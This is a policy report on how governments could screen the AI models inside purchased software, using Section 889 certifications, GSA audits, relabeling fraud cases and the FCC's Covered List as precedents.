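# Procurement screening as an ongoing check on AI models inside government software

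## How a noncompliant model can sit inside a purchased product

In procurement screening of AI models, a government sets conditions on the models inside the products it buys and checks whether sellers meet them. The conditions may concern where the model was developed, which company supplies it, or how it behaves. Governments already screened telecom equipment and ordinary software this way. AI models are harder to screen because the buyer often never receives the model. It runs on another company's servers, the product exchanges text with it, and whoever operates those servers can replace it without changing anything the buyer has installed.

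A noncompliant model is one that breaks a buyer's rule on origin, supplier or behavior. It can enter a product before the sale or months afterwards, and the seller may know no more about it than the buyer. This happens partly because of how governments buy software and partly because of how software companies obtain models.

### Who signs and who answers for the product

A US federal agency buys through a contracting officer, an official with written authority to sign, administer and end contracts. *1.602-1 Authority*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), requires the officer to ensure, before signing, that the purchase meets every applicable law, executive order and regulation. This includes any rules about AI models. But the officer doesn't have to be an engineer, and officials at all five agencies covered in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit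 for Congress, reported limited access to people such as data scientists and software engineers.

The company that signs the contract is the prime contractor, and it answers to the government for its suppliers. The *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that began in 2025, counts a company as a subcontractor if it supplies the prime contractor or "another subcontractor". The definition therefore covers any number of tiers, as when the seller's product relies on a second company's service, which relies on a third's.

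The prime contractor often did not write the software. Resellers such as Carahsoft sell other companies' products to agencies, and agencies can also order from a schedule, a catalog of preapproved vendors and prices that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. The reseller's role may be shrinking. GSA has asked resellers what value they add, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. Bloomberg Government's *Billion-Dollar IT Work Flows From Resellers Back to Tech Firms* (2026) describes an Army decision to expand one Salesforce subsidiary's contract from $99.7 million to $5.6 billion as a sign that agencies now prefer to buy from the original maker. Buying direct removes the reseller from the supply chain but not the maker's own suppliers.

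Under some contracts, the prime contractor must notify the contracting officer or get consent before signing a subcontract. The *FAR Overhaul* exempts contracts for commercial products and services from this requirement, and agencies buy most off-the-shelf software through such contracts. GAO notes that executive orders in 2025 pushed agencies toward commercial products wherever practicable. An officer can therefore lawfully buy an AI product without learning which company runs its model. Where consent is required, the standard clause in the Department of Energy's *Part 44* (2026) ordinarily keeps the prime contractor responsible for the work even after the subcontractor is approved.

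The government has no contract with the lower tiers. It reaches them through flow-down, meaning contract terms that the prime contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. For commercial suppliers the FAR limits flow-down to a fixed list of clauses and forbids agencies to demand others. An agency's own condition on AI models would thus stop at the prime contractor, unless a formal deviation from the rules carries it further or the prime contractor writes it into its private contracts. (GSA's AI clause, a deviation that took effect in October 2026, has flow-down terms of its own, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported.)

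The officer's evidence is usually a self-certification, the contractor's formal statement that it complies, which outsiders rarely check. Contractors file standing certifications on SAM.gov, the federal registration site for vendors. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the FAR rewrite changed which ones are required. Even an honest certification is only as reliable as the signer's knowledge, and the signer is at the far end of the supply chain from the model.

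### Where the model comes from

A software vendor can call a hosted model over an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The host keeps the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, so the vendor has only a model name, a price list and the outputs. The vendor can instead download an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone, and run it on its own servers. It can then compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the developer's original.

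The model in a product may be a derived model, made from a base model by further training, merging or compression. A derived model can carry a new name and a new company's branding, so a buyer who reads only the name can't tell what the base model was. Compression makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its outputs. One form of compression, called quantization, stores the model's weights at lower precision.

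A vendor may also leave the choice to a router, software that selects a model, or a host for a model, separately for each request. Companies called model gateways sell this service. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how one gateway does it. The customer names a model, and the gateway compares hosts by actual price, speed, spare capacity and failure rate. A weighted random draw sends most of the traffic to hosts close to the best, and the shares change within minutes when a host slows down. Some hosts serve compressed versions of the same model. A customer can restrict the draw to named hosts, filter by compression level and switch off backup hosts, which are on by default. OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* describes another feature, which sends a request to a different model from a list the customer supplies when the preferred one is down, overloaded or refuses to reply.

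OpenRouter tells its customer which model produced a reply and which company served it, as an example in a tutorial by the programming site Real Python shows. The customer is the software vendor, though, so a government employee using the software sees neither name unless the vendor chooses to show it.

Sometimes the buyer did not ask for a model. Officials told GAO that GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and that the vendor included a chatbot that met no requirement GSA had set. The main federal guidance on buying AI is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), an April memorandum from the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It excludes some of these products, namely common commercial ones with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. An agency could therefore follow the memorandum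 fully and still use models that no one had screened.

### Origin, supplier and behavior

A rule on origin concerns who developed a model and in which country. The April memorandum has a mild version, a policy of maximizing the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States"; a ban on models from a particular country would be stricter. Such rules are hard to write for derived models, because an American company can retrain a foreign base model and the rule has to specify whether the base counts. A rule on supplier concerns the company that sells or operates the model, whoever developed it. A rule on behavior concerns what the model produces. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December memorandum, set two rules on behavior for large language models, requiring truthful answers to factual questions and ideological neutrality.

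A model can break a rule about where it was made while complying with rules about who the agency buys from and how the model behaves. Suppose an American company runs an unaltered open-weight model from a Chinese developer on servers in Virginia. The model breaks a rule against Chinese-made models, but not a rule that only forbids buying from the Chinese developer, which receives no money or data. It may also pass every behavioral test the agency can think of.

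Checking a model's origin and supplier requires different evidence from checking its behavior. Origin and supplier are matters of history and contract, so the proof lies in records such as training logs, licenses, file fingerprints, invoices and routing logs. The model's outputs offer hints at best, since a model may name its maker when a user asks, but that name is also generated text. Records are weaker evidence of behavior. A test report from last spring describes the model as it was then, and the model in the product may have changed since. An agency can learn how the current model behaves only by putting questions to it and grading the replies. This is difficult too, because well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet, according to what officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO.

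OMB mostly tells agencies to request documentation. Under Vought's December memorandum, a solicitation for a language model must ask for the acceptable use policy, a summary "card" describing the model, system or data, user guides, and a way for users to report bad outputs. An agency may also ask about training done outside the United States, including the country, and about changes made by a vendor other than the developer. It must also request information about models built into other software. Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. Even an accurate model card, however, does not show that the model it describes is the one answering the agency's requests.

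### Four companies and one overnight swap

In an invented case, an agency buys a case-management assistant that reads benefit files and drafts summaries for caseworkers. The contract bars any model built on a base model from a listed country, bars services from listed companies, and requires accurate summaries. A reseller holds the contract. The software vendor that wrote the assistant sends each file to a model gateway, which forwards it to a host that runs a model derived from an open-weight base model.

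A purchased product can satisfy every rule on Monday and become noncompliant overnight. The host might replace its model with a cheaper one derived from a listed country's base model, while keeping the old label.

| Company | What it knows | What it tells the next company or the agency | What changes after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Which weights it loaded and where it got them; the base model, if the derived model's maker disclosed it | A model label and a price | Its own records show new weights |
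| Gateway | Which host served each request, at what price and speed | The model label and the host's name, with each reply | Same label, same host; perhaps a change in speed |
| Software vendor | Its own code, the model it requested, the gateway's replies | Documentation, and a list of suppliers if someone asks | Same label; perhaps some odd summaries |
| Reseller (prime contractor) | The product, the price, the vendor's assurances | A self-certification to the agency | Nothing; the certification is now false |

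By Tuesday morning, the product violates the agency's rule on origin. It still meets the rule on supplier, since the same four companies do the same jobs. Nobody knows whether it meets the rule on behavior until someone tests the summaries. Vought writes in the December memorandum that more information is usually available from sources closer to the original developer, and that what an agency can get through a third party depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

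If the host instead goes down and the gateway moves the traffic to a host the agency has barred, the agency has a supplier breach. The gateway and the vendor can both see the new host's name in the replies, though the vendor has to keep the replies and check them. Even the gateway knows only what it can find out about a host's internal practices. OpenRouter describes its listing of which hosts store users' data as its "best knowledge" and not a definitive source.

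### Checking once and checking again

A check at purchase covers the product on offer that day. Vought's April memorandum requires agencies to test proposed AI systems "to the greatest extent practicable" at this stage, and the assistant in the invented case would have passed. An ongoing check repeats the testing after the sale. The memorandum requires contract terms that let the agency monitor and evaluate a system regularly, for example quarterly or biannually, using test data that the vendor cannot see. Its provisions on changes to the product are weaker. Agencies "should consider" requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI components, and the memorandum only encourages them to demand a return to the previous version when a new one performs badly.

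Some agencies do not even have the right to test. Facing a deadline, officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a tool for drafting disaster-mitigation plans through an existing contract, because a new one would have taken too long. They told GAO that they then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

A gateway can shift traffic to another model within minutes, but quarterly tests are about 91 days apart, so they can miss a noncompliant model that runs only between them. If a host runs a noncompliant model for 30 days, starting on a random date, the chance that a quarterly test detects it is 30 in 91, or about one in three, assuming the test always detects a noncompliant model that is running.

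A silent model swap is any change of model that the buyer is not told about, whatever the motive. Many are innocent. A host may upgrade to a newer version, save money with a compressed one, or send traffic elsewhere during an outage, without realizing that a government customer three tiers away has a rule about it. A concealed swap can start from the same commercial pressures. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists cost and load balancing among the reasons a provider might substitute a model. But in a concealed swap, the company keeps a label it knows to be wrong or gives a false answer when a customer asks. An innocent swap breaks an origin rule just as much, but the right question will usually uncover it, because the records are accurate and the company has no reason to lie. To detect a concealed swap, the agency needs evidence that the company making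 the swap does not control.

The same questions apply to any real case. Who held the relevant fact, and did anyone with a duty to the government have access to it? Did the breach come to light through a record, a test, a tip or an accident? How long did that take, counting from the day the product stopped complying rather than from the first complaint? What did the check cost, including removing a product that people depended on? How could a company have evaded it? If the check is a self-certification, a prime contractor may be able to evade it just by not asking its supplier.

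## Section 889: contractors certify that they use no banned telecom equipment

US agencies already depend on self-certification to keep banned telecom equipment out of their purchases. Section 889 of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, enacted in August 2018, restricts equipment from five Chinese companies. Huawei and ZTE make telecom network equipment, Hikvision and Dahua make surveillance cameras, and Hytera makes two-way radios. The ban also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates, of which more than 400 are known, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's audit of GSA's vendor schedules, *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items, Putting Customers at Risk* (2023).

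Section 889's ban on equipment made by Huawei resembles a rule on an AI model's origin, and its ban on services provided by Huawei resembles a rule on the model's supplier. The section has no rule on how equipment behaves, so it bans even a Huawei router that works perfectly.

### What the law forbids

Part A, in force since August 13, 2019, bars agencies from obtaining any equipment, system or service that uses the banned equipment as a "substantial or essential component" of any system, or as critical technology in one. Part B, which took effect a year later, bars agencies from signing, extending or renewing a contract with a company that itself uses such equipment, even if the company uses it only for work unrelated to the government. A company that sells office chairs to the Army could lose its eligibility because its factory network uses a Huawei router.

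The FAR defines a substantial or essential component as any component necessary for the proper function or performance of a piece of equipment, system or service. An American company's alarm system therefore falls under the ban if it needs a Dahua camera to work. The law exempts equipment that can neither route user data nor allow anyone to view it. It also lets agencies buy services that connect to a third party's network, such as roaming, but this exception does not cover a contractor's own use.

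The Defense Department, GSA and NASA, which jointly issue the FAR, put Part B into effect in July 2020 with an interim rule published in the Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020). The rule covers purchases of every size, including those of ordinary commercial products. Part A applies to subcontractors at every tier, but Part B applies only to the prime contractor, because the statute refers only to companies with which an agency "enters into a contract". A subcontractor can therefore keep Huawei routers in its own offices, as long as the prime contractor does not use them.

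### From inquiry to waiver

A contractor starts by looking up the excluded companies on SAM.gov. It then makes a "reasonable inquiry", which is a search for any information in its possession about who produced or provided the equipment it uses. Under the July rule, this information is mainly documents and other records, and the inquiry need not include an internal or third-party audit. A contractor can search its invoices and inventories without opening devices to see who made the parts.

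The contractor then makes a representation, the FAR's term for this kind of self-certification. For Part A, it states whether it will provide banned equipment to the government. For Part B, it states whether it uses any itself, "after conducting a reasonable inquiry". Only the Part B statement has that qualifier, so there the contractor reports only what its inquiry found.

A contractor that answers yes must name the equipment's producer, brand and model number and explain its planned use. If the contractor answers no, the contracting officer may rely on that answer unless there is a reason to question it. The July rule required this form with every offer. A second interim rule, published in the Federal Register in August (*Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2020), let contractors answer once a year on SAM.gov starting October 26, 2020. Contractors that answered no there could skip the form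 on individual offers.

A contractor that discovers banned equipment while carrying out a contract, or learns of it from a subcontractor or any other source, has one business day to report it. The deadline runs from when the contractor finds out, not from when the equipment was installed, so a contractor that is unaware of the equipment can't miss the deadline.

Until August 13, 2022, the head of an agency could grant a one-time waiver of Part B. The contractor had to justify the extra time, list all the banned equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan for phasing it out. The agency had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, give it 15 days' notice and inform Congress within 30 days of granting the waiver. The rule's drafters expected the process to take at least a few weeks, and noted that an agency in a hurry could choose a bidder that needed no waiver. A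 contractor that disclosed a Huawei router thus risked losing the work to a rival that had found none, possibly because the rival had searched less thoroughly. The Director of National Intelligence can grant waivers under a separate power that does not expire.

The recent FAR rewrite kept the ban and moved it to FAR 40.202(d). *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 40* (Koses, 2025) applied the new text to all GSA purchases from November 3, 2025. Provision 52.240-90 now combines the Section 889 statements with several others on security, and clause 52.240-91 puts the prohibition into the contract. Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, warned that SAM.gov might not be updated in time, so vendors might still be asked for statements under the old provisions.

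### What the government expected it to cost

In July 2020 the three agencies estimated that Part B would cost the public at least $12 billion in its first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. They valued an hour of a contractor's time at $94.76, which is the hourly pay of a fairly senior federal employee, doubled to allow for overhead.

| Task | Assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the new form | 20 hours for each of 387,967 registered vendors | $735 million |
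| Reading the contract clause | 8 hours for each of 102,792 companies that win contracts | $78 million |
| Training staff | 4 hours for each registered vendor | $147 million |
| Completing the form | 3 hours, 378 times a year, for each company that wins contracts | $11 billion |
| Reporting discoveries | 3 hours for each of 5 reports from 5,140 companies | $7.3 million |
| Searching for banned equipment | No reliable data | Not estimated |
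| Replacing it | No reliable data | Not estimated |

Completing the form accounts for about 92% of the total. The total does not include the search that would make the answers worth having. The agencies acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" and expected that better information would probably raise the figure.

The estimate falls to $2.4 billion because, for later years, the agencies counted forms only from newly registered companies that win contracts, about 20,600 a year. This is odd because the July rule required the form with every offer from every company, and in the rule's paperwork section the agencies counted 38.9 million responses a year. Without the switch to yearly statements, the cost would have stayed close to the first-year level.

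The government's first-year cost came to another $11 billion, because the agencies assumed that an official would spend three hours reviewing each form. By August they were allowing five minutes to review a yearly statement. They also assumed that 20% of companies would answer no and skip the separate forms, though they said they had no way to know the actual share. At 20%, the public would save $2.2 billion in the first year, or about $1.9 billion after subtracting the $331 million that the new statement would cost contractors. The published figure is $1.6 billion. If 90% of companies had answered no, the same calculation would give savings of $9.9 billion before subtracting the cost of the statement.

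Industry groups objected to the timetable. The National Defense Industrial Association and the Professional Services Council asked Congress in March 2020 to delay Part B, Inside Defense reported. The July rule then gave companies one month to comply. The defense association and the Information Technology Industry Council raised concerns about that deadline too, according to Inside Defense's *DOD clarifies information from contractors to comply with Huawei, ZTE ban*. Before the rule came out, contractors had told officials they were confused about the ban's scope. In March 2021, seven months after Part B took effect, the defense association was still sending GSA its *Industry Questions on Section 889 Implementation* (2021).

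The July rule quotes one industry number, from the Rural Wireless Association, which expected the law to affect at least 25% of its carriers. That figure is a share of carriers, so it can't confirm or refute the official $12 billion cost estimate. A one-month deadline is hardest on companies that have to trace their suppliers and replace equipment, and the industry complaints were largely about these costs, which the government had not estimated.

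### How banned equipment came to light

Roughly every quarter, GSA checks the schedules with software that searches listings on GSA Advantage, the government's shopping site, for keywords linked to the banned companies. Specialists review the hits, and GSA hides any banned item from buyers. The GSA Office of Inspector General examined nine rounds of this process, from November 2018 to February 2022. The software flagged 2,787 items, and the specialists judged 32 of them, or about one in 87, to be banned.

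The 32 items were on 23 contracts. All 23 contractors had certified that they neither provided nor used prohibited items, so certification revealed none of the violations. Some of the items were antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, which a separate law bans, so not all of them breached Section 889. The result doesn't measure how many companies the certification deterred, since a vendor that dropped its Huawei products before signing would not be among the 23.

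The keyword search missed two listings whose descriptions named Dahua or ZTE. Auditors found them, and a GSA official later confirmed that one of the products was prohibited. Ten of the 32 banned items had returned to the site under slightly different part numbers, because GSA blocked items by identification number and a changed part number generated a new one. The official could not tell whether sellers had changed the part numbers on purpose, and later said that only two of the ten items still contained prohibited software. GSA also did not look for products from the banned companies' subsidiaries and affiliates until February 2022, two and a half years after Part A took effect.

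After GSA hid a banned product on its shopping site, the product could still appear on the contractor's price list, and agencies could order from that list. In one case GSA took more than three months to issue the contract change that removed an item. In another, a contractor with 30 days to update its price list took 140. The auditors examined 34 contracts, including all 23 from the keyword search, and found banned items on the price lists of four. GSA knew that at least one agency had bought a banned product, but it did not track which agencies had done so and could not warn them.

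A GSA assistant commissioner told the auditors that the contractor alone was responsible for compliance. The auditors disagreed, replying that GSA had to ensure that its contracts were lawful and should not rely only on the sellers' statements. Erickson (2024), the agency's deputy inspector general, told Congress that an audit had found that GSA itself had bought Chinese-made videoconference cameras and justified the purchase with misleading market research.

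A keyword search works only if the listing correctly names the product's manufacturer. Aventura Technologies, a surveillance equipment company on Long Island, New York, sold Chinese-made equipment as American-made from 2006 to 2019. Its customers included the Army, Navy and Air Force, and it sold at least $20.7 million of equipment to the US government, according to the South China Morning Post's *Aventura Technologies, which supplies US military, charged with selling illegal Chinese surveillance*. Prosecutors first put total revenue from the scheme at $88 million, Courthouse News reported. By the guilty plea in 2024, federal officials put it at more than $112 million, according to The Washington Times (2024).

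The scheme began to be exposed after Aventura sold 25 body cameras to the Air Force. SecurityWeek reported that security analysts found images stored on the devices, including the logo of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police. According to an article reposted on the forum MalwareTips, a member of the Air Force had earlier noticed Chinese characters on a device's built-in screen. Both accounts may be right, and the screen may have prompted the closer look, but the evidence for the logo is stronger. The government later intercepted shipments from China to Aventura's headquarters and secretly marked them, according to SecurityInformed.

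Aventura had tried to hide that its equipment was made in China. Prosecutors said it relabeled its merchandise and passed off a photograph of workers in a Chinese facility as one of its own assembly line. An executive also asked a Chinese manufacturer to hide the initials on its circuit boards in case customers noticed them. The manufacturer and people at Aventura knew where the equipment came from, and all of them profited from keeping this from the buyer. About twelve years passed before someone in the Air Force discovered it by chance. The analysts could then examine the cameras because the Air Force had them, whereas an agency that uses a hosted AI model has no device to examine.

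The Department of Justice's *Aventura Technologies, Inc. and its Senior Management Charged with Fraud, Money Laundering* (2019) announced a case against the company and seven current and former employees that included charges of fraud, money laundering and illegal importation. The charges did not involve Section 889, whose Part A had been in effect for less than three months. Aventura pleaded guilty in March 2024 to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud and to illegal importation, according to the IRS's *Aventura Technologies, Inc. pleads guilty to wire fraud and illegal importation* (2024).

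Another relabeling case did involve Section 889, which also bars state and local governments from spending federal grants and loans on the banned equipment. In January 2024, federal prosecutors charged the chief executive of Packetalk, a New Jersey surveillance company, with wire fraud and false statements. They alleged that he sold banned cameras to police departments, sheriffs and prosecutors while assuring them the cameras complied with Section 889. The company allegedly asked the manufacturer to remove its branding. Customers bought about $35 million of equipment, roughly $15 million of it with federal money. 404 Media's *New Jersey Used COVID Relief Funds to Buy Banned Chinese Surveillance Cameras* identified the manufacturer as Dahua, but Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, named Hikvision.

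That makes five discoveries, counting the schedules audit as two. Only GSA's keyword search was routine screening. The inspector general's audit found what the search had missed, and an online news report led the auditors to a Dahua subsidiary whose products were on three schedule contracts. Aventura was exposed by accident, and it is unclear what first drew investigators to Packetalk. Routine screening caught the most contracts, 23, but it found items whose listings contained a telltale name or part number. The two sellers that removed the original branding received more than $35 million in federal money between them, and no routine check is known to have stopped either. Five cases are too few to give a detection rate, and the count omits any relabeling scheme that remains undetected.

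### Does liability make contractors look?

Defenders of self-certification usually argue that lying is expensive. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment, and it rewards private individuals who sue on the government's behalf. While officials were drafting the Part B rule, contractors told them that they feared claims under the act. In the law journal article *Mind Your Due Diligence*, Kim called Section 889 "an emerging minefield" of potential violations.

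The word "knowingly" is the weakness, because it gives contractors a reason not to search thoroughly. A contractor that does may find a Huawei router, which it then has to report and either replace or risk losing the contract, so signing the form without searching leaves it with less to worry about. The definition of reasonable inquiry makes it easier not to search, because it covers only information the company already has. The inquiry will find little if the company never asks its suppliers who made their equipment.

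Some invented numbers show how strong the temptation not to search can be. Suppose a contractor sees a 10% chance that its network contains banned equipment. A thorough search costs $200,000 and replacing the equipment costs $1 million, so searching costs $300,000 on average. If the contractor doesn't search and the equipment is there, the government has a 5% chance of finding out and then a 20% chance of proving that the contractor acted knowingly, with a penalty of $10 million. The expected cost of not searching is 10% × 5% × 20% × $10 million, or $10,000. Because detection and proof are so unlikely, even a $100 million penalty would raise that cost to only $100,000.

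A company that avoids finding out whether it uses banned equipment can still be liable under the False Claims Act, because the Act's definition of "knowing" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Contractors also have a duty to inquire, and one that signs without doing so has made a false statement about its inquiry, even if its network contains no banned equipment. Under the one-day reporting rule, a single email from a supplier or competitor can end a contractor's ignorance. The three agencies also warned in the July Federal Register that an inaccurate representation is a breach of contract that can lead to termination. That threat is weaker for Part B than for Part A, since a contractor that searched its records and found nothing can argue that its statement was accurate as worded.

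Whistleblowers matter most because they can raise both of the low probabilities. An employee who once warned a manager about the routers can tell the government that they exist and prove that the company knew. If the chances in the example rise to 50% and 80%, the expected cost of not looking is $400,000, more than the cost of the search. The rewards are large enough to tempt people. Illumina, a maker of genetic sequencing systems, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity, according to Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight DOJ’s Enforcement Priorities*. The National Law Review reported that a former director of the company will receive $1.9 million of that, about 19%. The government maintained that Illumina's claims were false whether or not any breach had occurred.

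That case was about cybersecurity, however, and the threat of civil liability seems largely untested for Section 889. The Aventura and Packetalk cases were criminal, and both involved alleged deliberate concealment. They show that a seller who lies can face prosecution, but not that a careless seller faces much risk.

Liability probably works when someone at the company knows the truth or has seen enough to be suspicious. It works poorly when only a supplier knows, because the contractor then has no incriminating records and no employee with anything to report. The reseller of an AI product can easily be in this position. If it has only the software vendor's assurance, a reasonable inquiry will find nothing more. A duty to ask each supplier in writing would help, because the contractor's own files would then contain the answer or the refusal to give one.

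## The FCC's Covered List and the replacement of Huawei and ZTE equipment

Section 889 relies on contractors to report the banned equipment they sell or use. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecom networks and radio devices, can stop such equipment before it reaches any buyer. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before a company may import, advertise or sell them in the United States, according to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List can't get that authorization. This protects a government agency even if its contracting officer doesn't know about the list.

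### How the list works

The Covered List contains equipment and services that pose an "unacceptable risk" to national security. The first version, from March 2021, covered the five Chinese companies named in Section 889. Later additions include Kaspersky and several Chinese phone companies. The FCC can't add entries on its own initiative, as it explained in its July 2026 rule, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*. Congress or a national security agency must first determine that the equipment is dangerous.

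To get a device certified, its maker sends test data and documents to a certification body, an outside organization that reviews applications for the FCC. In November 2022 the FCC banned new authorizations for listed equipment, effective February 6, 2023, according to its Federal Register notice (FCC, 2023). Applicants must now attest that their device is not on the list and state whether they are on it themselves. This again relies on self-certification, although a reviewer also sees technical documents.

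The ban applies to all telecom and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, the list covers only certain uses, such as public safety and guarding government buildings. The FCC still generally refuses to authorize these three companies' equipment until it has approved a plan for keeping the equipment out of those uses, and it had approved no such plan by June 2026.

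The reviewers depend on laboratories for test data. By October 2025 the FCC had barred from its authorization program what its chairman called "Bad Labs", including ones in China.

### Parts, older models and foreign-made drones

The 2022 ban applied to finished devices, so a listed company could still supply parts, such as modular transmitters (ready-made radio units), for other makers' products. In October 2025 the FCC decided to stop authorizing devices that contain a listed company's modular transmitter. The July 2026 rule went further and covered "logic-bearing" hardware, which in practice means almost any chip. It excludes screws, cables and plain battery cells.

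The chip rule took effect on October 13, 2026. Nine days later, the FCC announced that it had blocked a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). Honest manufacturers may find it hard to comply because there is no central list of the companies whose parts trigger the ban, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley.

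The FCC had tried to collect some of that information by requiring each listed company to name its subsidiaries and affiliates by March 8, 2023. Dahua's Chinese parent company filed its list in September 2025, two and a half years late and only after an investigation had begun. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) proposed a penalty of $188,491, the legal maximum.

The FCC left software out of the chip rule, citing a lack of support in the public comments and "the challenges with enforcement and oversight", but it is still considering a software ban. The chip rule prevents a dashboard camera with a Huawei chip from getting authorization, but it would not stop one that runs a Huawei AI model on an American chip.

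The 2022 ban also left older authorizations in place, so shops could keep selling models approved before it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, told the FCC that these were "often functionally identical" to the newer, banned ones. In June 2026 the FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) ended imports and sales of older models of equipment added to the list in 2024 or earlier. Sellers may still offer Hikvision's older cameras for uses the list doesn't cover. One dealer had objected that Hikvision accounted for all of its revenue. FDD (2026) noted that owners can keep using the equipment they have.

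In December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the Covered List, with some exemptions. This was the first entry defined by where a product is made instead of which company makes it. Entries for foreign-made routers, power inverters and advanced robots followed in 2026. Device models that were already authorized stayed on the market, though in July the FCC proposed ending imports and sales of certain older drones.

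Two months before adding the new entries, the FCC had barred changes to equipment that was authorized first and listed later. For drones and routers, this rule would have blocked even software updates that fix security flaws, so the FCC waived it, and the waivers now run until 2029. An authorization describes a product as it was when the maker applied, and most software products change far more often than radios do.

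### Paying carriers to remove equipment

A ban on new sales does not remove equipment already on cell towers. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that Huawei and ZTE equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, according to a November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In 2019 FCC Commissioner Starks held a workshop on the problem called "Find It, Fix It, Fund It", according to *Commissioner Starks Statement Applauding Rip and Replace Appropriation*.

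Congress created a reimbursement program, usually called "rip and replace", in March 2020 and gave the FCC $1.9 billion for it late that year. The carriers' approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion, so the money covered about 38% of the estimated cost. The $3.08 billion shortfall lasted until December 2024, when Congress let the FCC borrow that amount from the Treasury. The FCC repaid the loan in 2026 after an auction of radio spectrum raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

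With full funding, the carriers had until May 8, 2026 to finish, but most missed the deadline. By June 15 they had certified completion of 53 of 126 projects, or 42%, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The December 2025 report had listed 13, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the estimates, and most of the unfinished projects received extensions.

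Fourteen years after the warning, more than half the projects were still incomplete. Carriers seem to have struggled less to find the Huawei and ZTE equipment than to replace it. In their latest status updates, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% delays with permits or site access. The earlier reports to Congress also blamed a lack of money.

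### Why carriers declared what they had

A cell-tower radio is a physical object at a known address, with a manufacturer's label and a serial number, and the carrier probably has the invoice. An inspector who doubts the carrier's account can check the radio in person. The FCC also had a manageable number of networks to follow, because the carriers that wanted funding came forward themselves.

Carriers had a reason to disclose Huawei routers under rip and replace because they could claim the cost of new ones. Under Section 889, a contractor that finds one has to report it and may lose work. The FCC worried instead that carriers would claim too much. Its reviewers compare claims with invoices and a catalog of typical prices, and carriers file progress updates every 90 days and spending reports twice a year. The FCC classified less than 0.1% of payments as improper.

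One recipient, Stealth Communications Services, denied inspectors access to two premises, and in May 2026 the FCC proposed a penalty of $14,000. A recipient that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem must repay everything it received, which is a much larger loss.

Reimbursing companies for replacements would not necessarily make all of them search, however. In the invented Section 889 example, searching cost 20 times as much as not searching, so the contractor would have had a reason to skip the search even if the government had paid for the replacement. Rip and replace avoided this problem because a carrier can find out fairly cheaply what it has installed. A reseller of AI software may have to persuade three other companies to open their records, so a similar program for AI might have to pay for the search too.

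### What the FCC still missed

A carrier's certificate of completion covers only the listed equipment that was in its network when it applied to the program, not anything installed later. The program also has no information about companies that never applied. The 42% figure is therefore a share of declared projects and doesn't measure how much Huawei and ZTE equipment remains in the country.

False or incomplete statements can also get a device through authorization. In October 2024 Luminys, a surveillance equipment company, sought authorization for a solar trailer with radio transmitters and stated that the trailer was not covered equipment. Luminys received approval within a day. Earlier that year, Dahua had sold its American subsidiary, Dahua USA, to an affiliate of Foxlink, the Taiwanese company that owns Luminys. Luminys's website described Dahua USA as part of Luminys. In November the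 House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) wrote to the FCC about reports that the sale was meant to evade the restrictions.

The FCC challenged the trailer's authorization in February 2025, about three and a half months after granting it. In June the FCC's *Second Order to Show Cause* (2025) tentatively concluded that the trailer's maker was an affiliate of Dahua USA, since Foxlink owned both. Dahua USA was dissolved in December, and the FCC's *Order* (2026) restored the authorization in January. This didn't require any change to the trailer, because a rule about suppliers can depend on company ownership, which inspecting the product won't reveal.

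Odyssey Robot, a drone company, allegedly claimed that its foreign-made drones were made in the United States. The FCC found out only because Odyssey had named an American assembler, though the application did not require it to, and the assembler denied having done the work.

Rebranding can hide a product's origin too. In February 2024, security researchers disclosed that hackers could view video from doorbell cameras sold by Eken. Within weeks, a company named Converge Beauty obtained new FCC identification numbers for electrically identical cameras. It did not have to submit new test results, and Eken employees had signed its application. The case did not involve the Covered List, but a listed company could use the same method. When a rebranded product gets its own certification, the FCC may receive nothing that links it to the original.

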